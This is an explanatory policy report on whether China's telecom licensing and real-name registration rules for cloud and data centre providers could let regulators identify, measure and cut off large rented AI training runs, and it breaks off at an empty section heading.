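# Could China's cloud licensing and real-name rules be used to meter rented AI compute?

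## What would it mean to meter rented AI compute?

In China, a company that rents out servers or cloud capacity needs a telecom licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It must also check and record each customer's legal identity before serving them, a duty called real-name registration. Both rules are older than today's large AI models. They matter for AI because many developers rent the computing power, or "compute", that they use to build and run their systems, and the firms they rent from fall under these rules. A government that wanted to watch or limit the largest AI projects could try to do so through those firms.

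Metering rented AI compute would mean identifying who holds the account, measuring how much they use the chips, and being able to cut off their access. An electricity company does roughly the same for households, without knowing whether the power went into an oven or a heater. Singling out the training of large models would also require finding out what the chips were used for.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

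An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-language guide from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, uses this feature to distinguish the most common kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), from an ordinary processor. Chinese sources often call an AI chip a "card", after the circuit board that carries it. A server holds several chips, and a cluster is a group of linked servers that can work on one task. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling.

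Developers train a language model by splitting a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and having the model predict each next token. Software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training run is the continuous job that repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular service answers so many requests that it can use as many chips as a training run.

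DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that the training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That is about 57 days for the whole cluster. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the chip-hours needed. Apertus-70B, a Swiss model with about a tenth as many parameters, took roughly 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 newer chips, or about two months, partly because it uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion.

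Memory is another obstacle to training on a few chips. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters fill 671 gigabytes, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore spread both the model and the training text across many chips. These chips must exchange results constantly, and one slow connection or broken chip can delay the next round of adjustments for all of them, so developers put them close together on a very fast network. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud firms could help enforce AI rules, treat physical closeness as a requirement of large training runs with current technology.

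Chinese sources describe the same pattern. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters need clusters of a thousand or even ten thousand cards, and very large runs last weeks or months, according to *云计算产业发展研究报告* (2026), a cloud industry report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. The pattern also holds for Chinese chips. The state-owned operator China Telecom and the equipment maker Huawei trained models, the largest with more than a trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and their *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) covers clusters of thousands of devices. A China Telecom manager told CCTV News that a new cluster of Chinese-made cards, in the ten-thousand-card class, could cut the training of a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months, according to *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026),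 which also announced the first all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 cards.

Discussions of metering often use three units: the FLOP, the EFLOPS and the card-hour. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total FLOP it uses. The largest runs worldwide probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm blog's summary of an expert review. An EFLOPS is a speed of 10^18 FLOP per second. MIIT put China's AI compute at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026). At full rated speed, which no real cluster sustains, that national stock would perform 10^26 FLOP in about eleven hours. A card-hour is a commercial unit equal to one chip in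 use for one hour. Converting it into FLOP requires knowing which chip was used and how heavily.

### How developers obtain compute

A developer that buys chips and runs them in its own data centre has no cloud provider to count its card-hours. Several of the largest technology groups, including Alibaba and Tencent, train models on their own chips and also rent out compute. Heim and colleagues warn that such a company could avoid a scheme aimed at customers by classifying its work as internal use.

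In colocation, the developer owns the machines but rents space, power and network connections in someone else's building. The building's owner can measure the electricity and network traffic but has no commercial reason to know how many chips are running or what they are doing.

A provider that rents out the machines themselves can observe their use much more closely. CAICT describes two main forms of rental for AI work: individual GPU servers, which a customer can keep for as long as it needs them, and dedicated clusters on which the provider has already set up the network and storage for training large models. Either way, the customer installs its own software and decides what to run. The provider maintains the hardware and bills the customer, but does not normally look at the customer's code or data.

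The last option is to buy a model's output by the token. The provider runs the model on its own chips, and the customer sends requests and pays for the text that goes in and comes out. The customer cannot train a large model from scratch because it never controls the chips. The provider can also be fairly sure what the chips are broadly being used for, since it runs the inference itself.

Both the card-hour and the token now appear in Chinese regulation. MIIT's notice on data centre billing, *工业和信息化部办公厅关于规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作的通知* (2026), lists them among the quantities that firms must bill accurately. The notice is dated 24 September 2026 and was published on 4 December. Its stated aims concern accurate bills and customers' rights, not AI training.

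### Four tasks

A regulator that wanted to meter rented compute would have to know who the customer is, how much compute they use and what they use it for, and be able to stop that use. Heim and colleagues call these tasks identity verification, compute accounting, workload classification and enforcement. A regulator may be able to do some of them but not others, as the example of a hypothetical customer shows.

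Suppose a company called Blue Kite rents 2,000 cards from a licensed cloud provider for 60 days. The provider has recorded Blue Kite's legal identity and billed it for 2.88 million card-hours, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. From these records, a regulator can learn who the customer is and how much compute it rented.

It still does not know whether Blue Kite trained a large model. The company may have used all 2,000 cards for one training run, or run ten separate projects on 200 cards each, at 288,000 card-hours apiece. (That is realistic for a smaller job, since one late stage in training the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 took about 258,000.) Or it may have trained nothing and spent the two months answering chatbot users' questions. The bill is identical in all three cases. Heim and colleagues call the total a "compute budget", which the customer can divide as it likes.

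The regulator could ask Blue Kite what it was doing, but checking the answer would be harder. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American providers verify their largest customers and the owners behind them, and report risky customers to the government. They thought it would be easy to establish how much compute a customer used, because providers already charge for chips by the hour. They were more cautious about establishing its purpose, because training and inference can both take a great deal of compute, providers sell privacy as part of the service, and some have designed products that make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

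The bill does set an upper limit on the computing a customer did. A customer billed for 50,000 card-hours cannot have used them to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, so a regulator could ignore nearly all customers and look closely at a few. But a customer can evade this check by splitting its work among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim compare this to "structuring" in American banking, where people broke up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 level at which banks had to report them.

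Evidence from outside the bill could also help. Providers often collect data on the traffic between servers and on how steadily the chips are working. Heim and colleagues judged that these data would probably be enough to recognise large training runs, though they expected more trouble with customers who disguise their work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used power draw to distinguish training from inference on a single chip. A regulator might not be able to get such evidence even where it exists.

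Stopping the use is technically simple because the provider controls the hardware and can suspend an account at any time. Egan and Heim count this as a major advantage of rented chips over exported ones. It is harder to stop only the use that breaks the rule. If the rule capped each customer's total card-hours, the regulator would not need to know what Blue Kite was doing. It would need to know under a cap on the size of a single training run, because cutting off all 2,000 cards might shut down a chatbot that the rule never covered.

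### The agencies

Several Chinese bodies have a claim to part of this work. MIIT licenses and supervises telecom, data centre and cloud businesses. It has also ordered automated monitoring of compute resources in all 31 mainland provinces and at major compute firms by the end of 2026, according to Wang and Sun's (2026) report for the state broadcaster, *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*. Its provincial branches, the communications administrations, supervise the licensed firms locally.

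The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, personal data and public AI services. It shares its staff and offices with a Communist Party body, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, according to a translator's note to MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration issued that plan jointly with MIIT and four other bodies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, steers construction of a national network of computing centres. Its subordinate, the National Data Administration, receives a live database covering 70% of the country's compute, according to the laboratory director Gao Wen in ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, enforce network security law and investigate online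 crime.

These responsibilities overlap. In 2026, for example, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration jointly invited compute suppliers to join two municipal platforms, on condition that they report the type and scale of their resources (Shanghai Data Bureau, *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026).

### The hypothesis

China may be able to meter rented compute with the rules it already has. Large training runs need thousands of chips in one place for weeks, which few developers can afford to build for themselves and few firms can rent out. CAICT names Alibaba Cloud, China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud, China Mobile's cloud business, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud as the leaders in renting out basic cloud infrastructure. Each of these firms needs a state licence to operate, must know its customers' legal identities, has to measure their usage to bill them, and can cut them off.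 If most large training runs take place on these firms' machines, the state could meter them by asking a handful of companies for records they already keep, without putting monitoring devices in the chips or creating a large new inspectorate.

The idea is more attractive in China than in the United States because China already requires cloud providers to check customers' identities. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American providers had no obligation to do so before giving customers access to advanced AI compute, so a know-your-customer scheme had to start by creating one. The idea still assumes that the developers of the largest models rent their chips, that the name on an account is that of its actual user, and that billing records can show what a customer's chips were doing.

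## Who needs a licence to rent out compute in China?

China licenses the rental of computers as a telecommunications business. The State Council's *Telecommunications Regulations* (issued in 2000, revised in 2016) require anyone running a telecom business in China to have a permit from MIIT or a communications administration. They define telecommunications as sending or receiving speech, text, data, images or any other information over wired, wireless or optical systems. That definition does not mention computing, but the permits follow an official catalogue of telecom services that includes data centres, so the Regulations cover rented chips.

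MIIT's *Classification Catalogue of Telecommunications Services (Version 2015)* (2015) lists "Internet data center services" as category B11. Code B covers value-added services, most of which run on top of basic services such as telephone networks. A firm is in category B11 if it uses machine rooms to house, maintain or manage customers' servers, or if it offers the "lease of database systems, servers and other equipment". The catalogue doesn't name GPU rental, but this wording covers it because the servers leased can include those with AI chips.

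The 2015 edition also added the cloud sub-category, called "Internet resource collaboration services". It covers data storage and the tools to develop, deploy and run internet applications, supplied over a network from data-centre equipment. The service must allow shared use and offer "availability at any time, use as needed, expansion at any time". Calculation is again missing from the list, but the description fits AI compute well. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)* (2026) defines AI compute services similarly, as pooled GPUs and other chips that customers reach over the internet and use on demand, in measurable amounts.

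MIIT has held for years that cloud services count as data centre services and need the licence. USITO's *IDC Gives Licensing Requirement Readout at Trusted Cloud Summit*, an undated note from an American technology trade association, reports that an official, Zhang Jianhua, told cloud companies this while acknowledging that the industry felt it was wearing a straitjacket. MIIT amended the catalogue in June 2019, but Zhong Lun (2023), a Chinese law firm, still takes its legal definition of a data centre from the 2015 text.

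### Which businesses need one?

The dividing line between a data centre business and a property business is roughly the rack, the metal frame that holds the servers. A firm that rents out a building with power, cooling, fire protection and security needs no data centre licence, according to Gong and Luo, in *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)*, but a firm that rents out racks, servers or storage does. The same line appears in a guide from a company that sells licensing help to foreign firms, by Sabio (2025), in *What is China’s B11 (IDC) License and Who Needs One?*

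*China Makes Updates to Catalog of Telecommunication Business* (Huang, 2016) gives the most useful early interpretation of the rules for cloud services. Renting out virtual machines already matched the older concept of leasing equipment, and platforms for building software most likely fell into the new sub-category. Finished software delivered over the internet was harder to classify because some of it looked more like an "information service", which requires a different licence.

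| Business | Data centre licence? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud renting out machines or development platforms | Yes | Cloud sub-category; Huang |
| GPU servers rented out from a data centre | Yes | Gong and Luo |
| Colocation | Yes | Catalogue; Sabio |
| Landlord supplying only space, power, cooling and security | No | Gong and Luo; Sabio |
| Company running a cluster for its own work | No, on the wording | The catalogue covers services for "users" |
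| Reseller supplying cloud capacity in its own name | Probably | Sabio |
| GPU servers leased to a customer that houses them itself | Unclear | The catalogue expects the provider to have a machine room |
| Model output sold by the token | Unclear | Huang, on finished software |

Sabio also lists "machine room rental" among the licensed services, meaning an enclosed space that customers fill with their own equipment and manage themselves. A developer that leases a whole hall, with power and cooling but no racks, could therefore either need a licence or fall under the landlord's exemption.

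The exemption for a company's own cluster matters more for metering, because some of the largest developers train on chips they own. Category B11 covers services that one party provides to another, so a developer that computes only for itself doesn't need a B11 licence, though it may need a different telecom licence to offer a chatbot to the public. The definition does not address technology groups that keep their chips in one subsidiary and let other subsidiaries use them.

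Leasing can separate the owner of the chips from the firm that runs them. Hongjing Technology's *关于宏景科技股份有限公司申请向特定对象发行股票审核问询函的回复报告* (2025), a filing to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, describes the contractor's move from "smart city" projects into AI compute in 2023. In October 2024, Hongjing agreed to supply 128 AI servers to a customer named only as Company X, for about 409 million yuan. Under the terms described in its lawyers' opinion, *补充法律意见书（一）* (2025), Company X pays monthly for three years and then makes a final payment, and Hongjing remains the legal owner until that payment. Company X keeps the servers in a data centre it runs and uses them to supply compute to a well-known internet company.

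Company X needs a data centre licence under any reading of the rules, because it provides computing to a customer from its own machine room. It is less clear whether Hongjing needs one for this deal. Hongjing leases out servers, which is a listed activity, but the servers sit in someone else's machine room, and the catalogue requires data centre operators to provide the machine rooms themselves. The lawyers concluded that the deal needed no financial-leasing permit, but that permit is separate from the telecom licence.

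Resellers are also hard to classify. An agent that only introduces customers, who then sign with the cloud provider, is probably outside B11. A reseller that signs its own contracts and supplies the service under its own name looks much more like a cloud provider, and according to Sabio's guide, every provider of cloud services needs the licence. Such a reseller might struggle to qualify without a machine room. The uncertainty about token sellers matters little for training runs, because token sellers' customers never control the chips.

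A new kind of compute product would still be supervised if the catalogue didn't list it, because a firm must file with the local regulator before starting an unlisted telecom business (Conventus Law, 2016). But the Regulations apply to activity inside China, so a Chinese developer that rents chips in Southeast Asia from a local provider may not deal with any Chinese licence holder. Hongjing plans to develop the compute market in Southeast Asia.

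### Applying for the licence

A firm that operates in one province applies for a licence from the communications administration there and needs registered capital of at least 1 million yuan, while one that operates across provinces applies to MIIT and needs 10 million. According to Gong and Luo, a firm also needs suitable staff, premises and technical plans, and the ability to serve customers over the long term, and its owners and managers must not be on MIIT's list of dishonest telecom operators. The capital requirement is low for this business, since the amount needed for a national licence would buy only three of Company X's servers, at about 3.2 million yuan each.

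Sabio gives more demanding practical requirements, including a machine room of at least 300 square metres, two independent power supplies and ten technical staff, two of them dedicated to information security. The applicant must build its data centre and management systems before it applies, and have a testing body chosen by MIIT evaluate four of those systems:

- a filing system for websites, IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and domain names;
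- a platform for managing customers' network connections and resources;
- an information security management system;
- a system for monitoring the safe operation of the machine room.

These systems reflect an industry that mostly hosted websites. They record some information about customers, but the tests, as Sabio describes them, don't count AI chips or the hours they run. A provider can therefore pass all four tests without showing the regulator that it could measure a training run.

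Officials then review the documents and inspect the site. Gong and Luo give a review period of up to 60 days, but Sabio reports that it takes 60 to 90 business days in practice, or up to six months in complicated cases. The licence lasts five years.

The licence also states which part of the business its holder may run. Gong and Luo distinguish three versions: data centre services without the cloud, the cloud alone, or both. According to the law firm Han Kun's *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（二）*, operators must stay within the scope they receive. A colocation company with the first version cannot start selling cloud services under that licence when demand for AI grows. MIIT can therefore tell from the licence register which firms may sell cloud capacity, but not which of them own AI chips.

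Supervision continues after a firm gets its licence. The *Administrative Measures on Telecommunications Business Permits* (2017), MIIT's main rules on obtaining and using a licence, require holders to accept and cooperate with inspections. In a 2020 notice to foreign-invested telecom firms, MIIT explained that licensed firms must file an annual report on their business, supply data for monitoring the telecom market, and undergo random inspections and credit ratings. These duties give the regulator a regular way to get information from each firm, though a list of customers and their card-hours would be much more detailed than an annual business report.

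### Borrowed licences and sublet servers

Licensing is a weak basis for metering if the licensed firm does not run the service. For example, a licence holder might let an unlicensed partner trade under its licence and call the arrangement technical cooperation. MIIT's licensing measures prohibit holders from transferring a licence in any form.

In November 2016 MIIT proposed stricter cloud rules in a draft notice, which the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2016) summarised during the one-month consultation. The draft confirmed that providers in the cloud sub-category needed the data centre licence, restricted their cooperation with unlicensed partners and targeted licence borrowing. Cloud platforms would have to be in China and use approved gateways for connections abroad. Telecom companies would not be allowed to supply network connections to unlicensed clouds, which would have let MIIT act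 against those clouds through the firms that carried their traffic.

MIIT does not appear to have issued a final version. The later guides by Gong and Luo and by Sabio set out the licensing rules without mentioning one. The basic requirement to hold a licence comes from the Regulations and the catalogue, so it does not depend on the draft, but the detailed limits on cloud partnerships have a weaker legal basis.

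In January 2017 MIIT did launch a related campaign, a clean-up of the internet access market that was to run until the end of March 2018. The communications administrations were to look for unlicensed operators, firms working outside their permitted area or services, and licence holders that lent out their credentials. MIIT also barred data centre and internet access companies from subletting IP addresses, bandwidth and similar network resources to other firms for use in the same businesses. The ban was aimed at chains of middlemen in network access. A GPU server may not count as a network access resource, so the ban may not cover subletting AI compute.

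Such subletting happens openly. Hongjing rents servers from other owners, assembles them into working clusters and rents them out again. The Shenzhen exchange asked why the customers did not rent directly from the owners. Hongjing's lawyers answered that the arrangement had a commercial purpose, that it was normal in the industry, and that Hongjing did the technical work of integrating the machines. They also found nothing in the leases that prohibited subletting, and said the owners knew who Hongjing's customers were and what the final use was. Their answer concerned the contracts, so it does not settle how telecom rules apply to each firm in the chain.

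Another Hongjing project shows how one cluster can involve several regulated businesses. The company plans to rent existing racks in the Tonghu data centre in Huizhou, install its own servers and sell the compute. On Gong and Luo's reading, renting out the racks and renting out the servers each need a licence. A regulator that asked only the rack owner for its customers would get Hongjing's name, but not the name of the firm using the chips, which would be Hongjing's customer or perhaps a customer further along.

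### Foreign providers

For most of the licence's history, foreign companies could hardly obtain it. China made no commitment to open data centre services when it joined the World Trade Organization. Before the current pilots, only investors from Hong Kong and Macao could enter the market, and they could own at most half of a joint venture, as Han Kun's *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（三）* explains. Huang knew of only one or two Hong Kong-backed firms that had received the licence by early 2016. Foreign cloud companies instead worked through licensed Chinese partners. Microsoft used 21Vianet, and Amazon used Sinnet for its Beijing service.

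The licensing procedure depends on a company's ownership as well as where it is registered. According to Gong and Luo, a Chinese company listed abroad goes through the procedure for foreign investors if foreigners hold 10% or more of it. If they hold less than 10% and its largest shareholder is Chinese, it can use the domestic procedure.

In April 2024 MIIT opened pilots that removed the foreign ownership limit on data centre services in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. It granted the first approvals in February 2025. In October 2025 Sabio counted only 13 wholly foreign-owned companies with any value-added telecom licence under the pilots. Sabio called the process exceptionally difficult and said approvals went mainly to well-known multinationals. By June 2026 MIIT had approved 166 foreign-invested firms (China Daily, *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for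 value-added telecom services*, 2026). That total covers several kinds of service, including internet access and information services, so fewer firms can rent out compute.

Sabio describes a general limit of 50% foreign ownership outside the pilot areas. Gong and Luo, like Han Kun, describe a narrower opening there for data centres, which in practice admits only investors from Hong Kong and Macao. A foreign provider that sets up in China and gets the licence is under the same supervision as a Chinese one. Opening the market would weaken metering only if foreign firms could serve customers in China without a licence, and the pilots do not allow that.

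### A new category for compute?

MIIT may rewrite the catalogue's definitions. It says in its 2026 to 2030 plan for the information and communications sector that it will "study revising" the catalogue, improve licensing standards and issue rules for commercial trials of new telecom services. The plan gives no date for the revision and doesn't list the changes.

The plan does not propose a separate category for compute services, although compute is one of its main subjects. MIIT expects China's AI compute to grow from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030 and wants a unified national market for compute services. It also intends to write rules on connections between computing facilities, their service quality and responsibility for running them safely. MIIT could therefore introduce some compute-specific regulation without any change to the catalogue.

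A new category could still make metering easier. Under the current one, a firm with 10,000 AI chips and a firm that hosts small business websites can hold the same licence. If MIIT defined AI compute rental separately, it could identify the relevant sellers from its register and write testing and reporting requirements to suit them. It could also settle uncertain cases, such as leased servers in a customer's machine room. The 2015 revision is a precedent for a smaller change, since MIIT added the cloud to an existing category instead of creating a new licence.

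### What the licence reveals

An applicant gives the regulator details of its ownership, premises and technical plans and, according to Sabio, a list of its servers and network equipment with their specifications. This information is useful, but it describes the seller only at the time of the application.

The licence contains no information about individual sales. MIIT could look up the provider used by Blue Kite, the hypothetical customer with 2,000 rented cards, and confirm that it may sell cloud services. The licence would not show Blue Kite's name, how many cards the customer rents, or whether the provider had rented the servers from another company.

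## What must a provider know about its customers?

A telecom licence identifies the firm that sells compute, and two national laws require that firm to identify its customers. The older one is the Cybersecurity Law, which the national legislature passed in 2016 and amended in October 2025. Its identity rule, formerly Article 24, became Article 26 when the amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, network operators must require "true identity information" from users when they sign an agreement or confirm a service, and must refuse to serve anyone who does not provide it.

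Article 26 doesn't clearly apply to rented chips. It covers network access, domain names, telephone lines and services "such as information publication or instant messaging", but doesn't mention servers or the cloud. A cloud company is certainly a network operator, because the law's definition includes anyone who provides network services, but a customer who rents GPUs for a calculation may not be buying one of the listed services.

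Article 21 of the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since 1 December 2022, removes the doubt by applying the same duty to a longer list of services. The list includes server hosting, space rental and cloud services, so it covers both colocation and rented GPUs. The article sets no minimum purchase, so a provider has to identify a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon as well as a company that rents 2,000 for two months.

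The fraud law also has heavier penalties. Its maximum fine is 5 million yuan, compared with 500,000 yuan under the Cybersecurity Law for a provider that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. Regulators can also suspend the business or revoke its licence under either law, which a large cloud company would fear far more than the fine.

Neither article specifies which documents a customer must show or how the provider should check them. The providers have worked that out for themselves.

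### How a company signs up

Suppose Blue Kite, the hypothetical company that rents 2,000 cards, wants an Alibaba Cloud account. Alibaba Cloud's *Identity verification overview* cites both laws and states that customers cannot buy, renew or use most services until they verify their identity.

Alibaba Cloud offers companies four ways to do this. In the fastest, Blue Kite enters its name or its unified social credit code, the ID number given to every registered organisation in mainland China. Its legal representative, the person registered to act for the company, then scans their face in the payment app Alipay. The check usually takes a few minutes, and Blue Kite doesn't have to upload its business licence.

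Blue Kite's legal representative need not take part if the company chooses the bank-deposit method. An employee uploads a photo of the business licence, enters the company's bank details and confirms their own identity through Alipay. Alibaba Cloud then sends a small deposit to the account to verify it, which can take up to seven business days. The other two methods use a licence photo and an Alipay account belonging to the company or its legal representative.

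Tencent Cloud's procedure is similar but uses WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Tencent Cloud's *Public Service*, a help page last updated in March 2026, describes instant verification by the legal representative and a slower method using a bank transfer. An unverified customer cannot buy services or use resources it already has. Tencent Cloud also checks periodically that each corporate customer still exists and that its name matches its code. If a company has been deregistered, its account loses verified status, which interferes with new purchases and automatic renewals.

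Smaller platforms may enforce the rule less strictly. SiliconFlow, an AI platform, cites the Cybersecurity Law but says only that unverified accounts cannot add money or request invoices. Being unable to add money would still stop unverified users from buying much compute.

After these checks, the provider knows which company opened the account. Alibaba Cloud keeps the company's full name and identity number, which the account holder can view after an extra security step. The provider can then link bills and usage records to a legal entity instead of a username.

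Customers who run public websites must file their sites with the authorities, which adds another identity check. The filing fails if the name on it differs from the verified name on the cloud account, according to Tencent Cloud's *Introduction to Account Ownership in Real-name Authentication*. This helps connect a chatbot's website to the company that rents its servers, but it doesn't help with training runs, which don't need a public website.

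### Individuals, foreigners and resellers

Individuals can verify themselves with an identity card and a face scan. One person can verify up to six accounts at Alibaba Cloud and three at Tencent Cloud, while a company can verify up to ten at either. Alibaba Cloud offers individuals a narrower range of products than it offers companies.

The line between personal and company accounts is not always clear. Tencent Cloud warns businesses against verifying a company account with an employee's personal identity, because the company may have trouble with the account if that employee leaves. A regulator checking such an account would see the employee's name and might not learn who the employer was.

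Whether a foreign customer must verify its identity depends on where the machines are. Alibaba Cloud sends companies registered outside mainland China, including those in Hong Kong, to its international site, but says customers there still need verification for services that run on mainland machines. *Who is required to complete real-name registration* lists what a foreign company must provide: its country of registration, name, registration number and address, and images of its registration certificate. On the same page, Alibaba Cloud advises customers who cannot complete the process to choose the Hong Kong region instead. A Chinese developer's foreign affiliate could therefore avoid this check by renting outside the mainland.

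A reseller that supplies cloud services under its own name should fall under Article 21, which would require it to identify its own customers. The original cloud provider knows who the reseller is, but Article 21 does not require the reseller to give the provider its customers' names.

Under Article 12 of the fraud law, businesses that buy SIM cards, install them in connected devices and sell the devices must verify the final users and send their identities to the telecom company that issued the cards. A similar rule for compute would help identify who uses the servers that companies such as Hongjing sublet.

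### What providers don't have to ask

The most important omission is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Article 21 doesn't require cloud providers to identify that person, and Alibaba Cloud's list of sign-up materials doesn't include an ownership chart or shareholder register. A company's legal representative may be a hired manager with no stake in the business.

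Banks have a stricter duty. Article 15 of the fraud law requires them to carry out due diligence on their customers and identify beneficial owners, both when opening an account and throughout the relationship. A cloud provider that verifies Blue Kite with a small deposit relies indirectly on the checks done by Blue Kite's bank, but doesn't receive the findings. A bank in China may therefore already have information about Blue Kite's owners that the cloud provider lacks.

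Cloud providers don't have to ask what the compute is for, because Article 21 only requires them to check the customer's identity. The legislature could have required them to ask, since Article 23 of the same law requires firms that package or distribute mobile apps to check each app's function and purpose as well as its developer's identity.

The identity check is the same whatever the size of the job. Alibaba Cloud's sign-up guide lists the same documents whether a company wants one server or several thousand. The sales team would naturally ask more questions about a large order, and the provider will measure the customer's use for billing, but neither is part of real-name registration.

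Providers also don't have to find out which accounts belong to the same corporate group. Accounts held by one company are easy to link because they share a credit code, but linking the accounts of different companies is optional. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Enterprise multi-account*, one company can invite another into a group structure, but the second company has to agree. Baidu AI Cloud offers a similar service that lets a parent account manage the money and resources of the accounts below it. These tools make administration easier, but a group that wants to hide its total use can choose not to use them.

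The limit of ten accounts per company doesn't solve this, because it is the provider's default and customers who need more can ask their account manager. It also applies separately at each provider. Under the fraud law, national rules limit how many phone cards and bank accounts a person can hold, and regulators organise checks across companies, but the law has no such system for cloud accounts.

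A draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, which the Ministry of Public Security released for comment in January 2026, may narrow some of these gaps. Article 13 would make customers of server hosting, space rental and similar services register their identity, the address of the installation and the "scope of use". The draft doesn't specify how detailed the scope of use must be, so a customer might satisfy it with "software development", and a regulator couldn't tell from that whether the customer was training AI models.

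Article 13 also doesn't name cloud services, although another article in the draft does. Article 13 clearly covers colocation, but it would cover GPU rental only if the authorities count rental as one of the "similar" services. Article 18 would require internet companies to limit how many accounts a person or organisation can open. Nothing in the draft would require cloud providers to identify beneficial owners.

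### Borrowed and sold accounts

An account registered under a genuine name may still be used by someone else. The registered company might lend its login or sell the account, or a criminal might open one with stolen company details. On its help page, Tencent Cloud tells customers what to do if someone has used their personal or company information to verify an account, and advises them to buy accounts only from Tencent Cloud or its authorised agents.

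Article 31 of the fraud law bans the illegal sale, rental or lending of internet accounts, a term broad enough to include cloud accounts. It also bans opening accounts in someone else's name and helping others pass identity checks. The police can confiscate the proceeds and impose a fine of up to ten times their value. If the proceeds are under 20,000 yuan, or there are none, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan. In serious cases, the police can also detain the offender for up to 15 days.

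The police still regard this as a large problem. In its explanation of the draft cybercrime law, the Ministry of Public Security describes an underground industry that supplies criminals with phone cards, accounts, network lines and equipment. The draft would require companies to verify account users repeatedly, with extra checks when an account's activity is unusual. These checks could matter for metering because they concern the person using the account, while ordinary sign-up checks concern the person or company that opened it.

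The draft would also ban anyone from knowingly supplying cloud services or "compute aggregation and rental" to people who commit crimes online. The ministry evidently thinks criminals might use rented compute, but its concern is fraud and other cybercrime, so the proposed ban is weak evidence that AI developers are borrowing accounts for training runs.

Borrowing is also less practical for a large cluster than for a messaging account. The registered company controls the contract, and its name appears on the invoices by default. It could take back or close the account, so a developer would have to trust it with weeks of expensive work. An open sublease gives the developer much the same access with less risk.

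Accounts can also change hands lawfully. Alibaba Cloud's *Change a business entity or update a company name* lists acquisitions and restructurings among the reasons for moving an account from one company to another. Tencent Cloud lets a company change its verified identity, usually after a 30-day wait. An investigator would therefore need to know who held an account on the dates of the training run, not just who holds it now.

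### The American proposals

American researchers and officials took the opposite approach. Egan and Heim wanted detailed checks on a very small group of customers, starting with those who used as much compute as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

Providers would track each customer's accumulated compute use and might set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would be either far below the threshold or clearly above it.

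| | Chinese identity rules | Egan and Heim's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Nearly all, whatever they rent | Only those at or near the threshold |
| Company's legal identity | Required | Required, with directors and senior managers |
| Beneficial owners | Not required of cloud providers | Anyone with at least 25% ownership or substantial control |
| Purpose | Not required | A general description |
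| Customers who sublet | No duty to look further | Provider investigates the sub-lessees where relevant |
| Later changes | Providers recheck accounts suspected of fraud | Provider watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose |
| Comparing customers with other providers | Not required for cloud accounts | Required, with privacy protections |
| Reports to government | Leads about fraud | Customers who match a high-risk profile |

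China could combine the two approaches. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for every cloud customer and detailed ones for those above the threshold. China already has the first layer, at least on its own territory, so it would only need to add the second. Egan and Heim also expected companies to have their ownership details ready because banks ask for them, and Article 15 of the fraud law makes that likely in China too.

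Their light layer would have built on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, which told the US Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify account holders to combat cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department proposed requiring American providers to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was narrower than the Chinese rules, which also cover domestic customers, but more demanding about ownership and training. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the AI reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on the separate 2021 order.

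Egan and Heim recount that American regulators left the bank reporting rules largely unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. China's largest cloud providers have avoided low compliance with basic identity checks by building them into the purchase process. If Beijing required more detailed checks above a threshold, customers would have a new reason to split their orders.

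### One group, five customers

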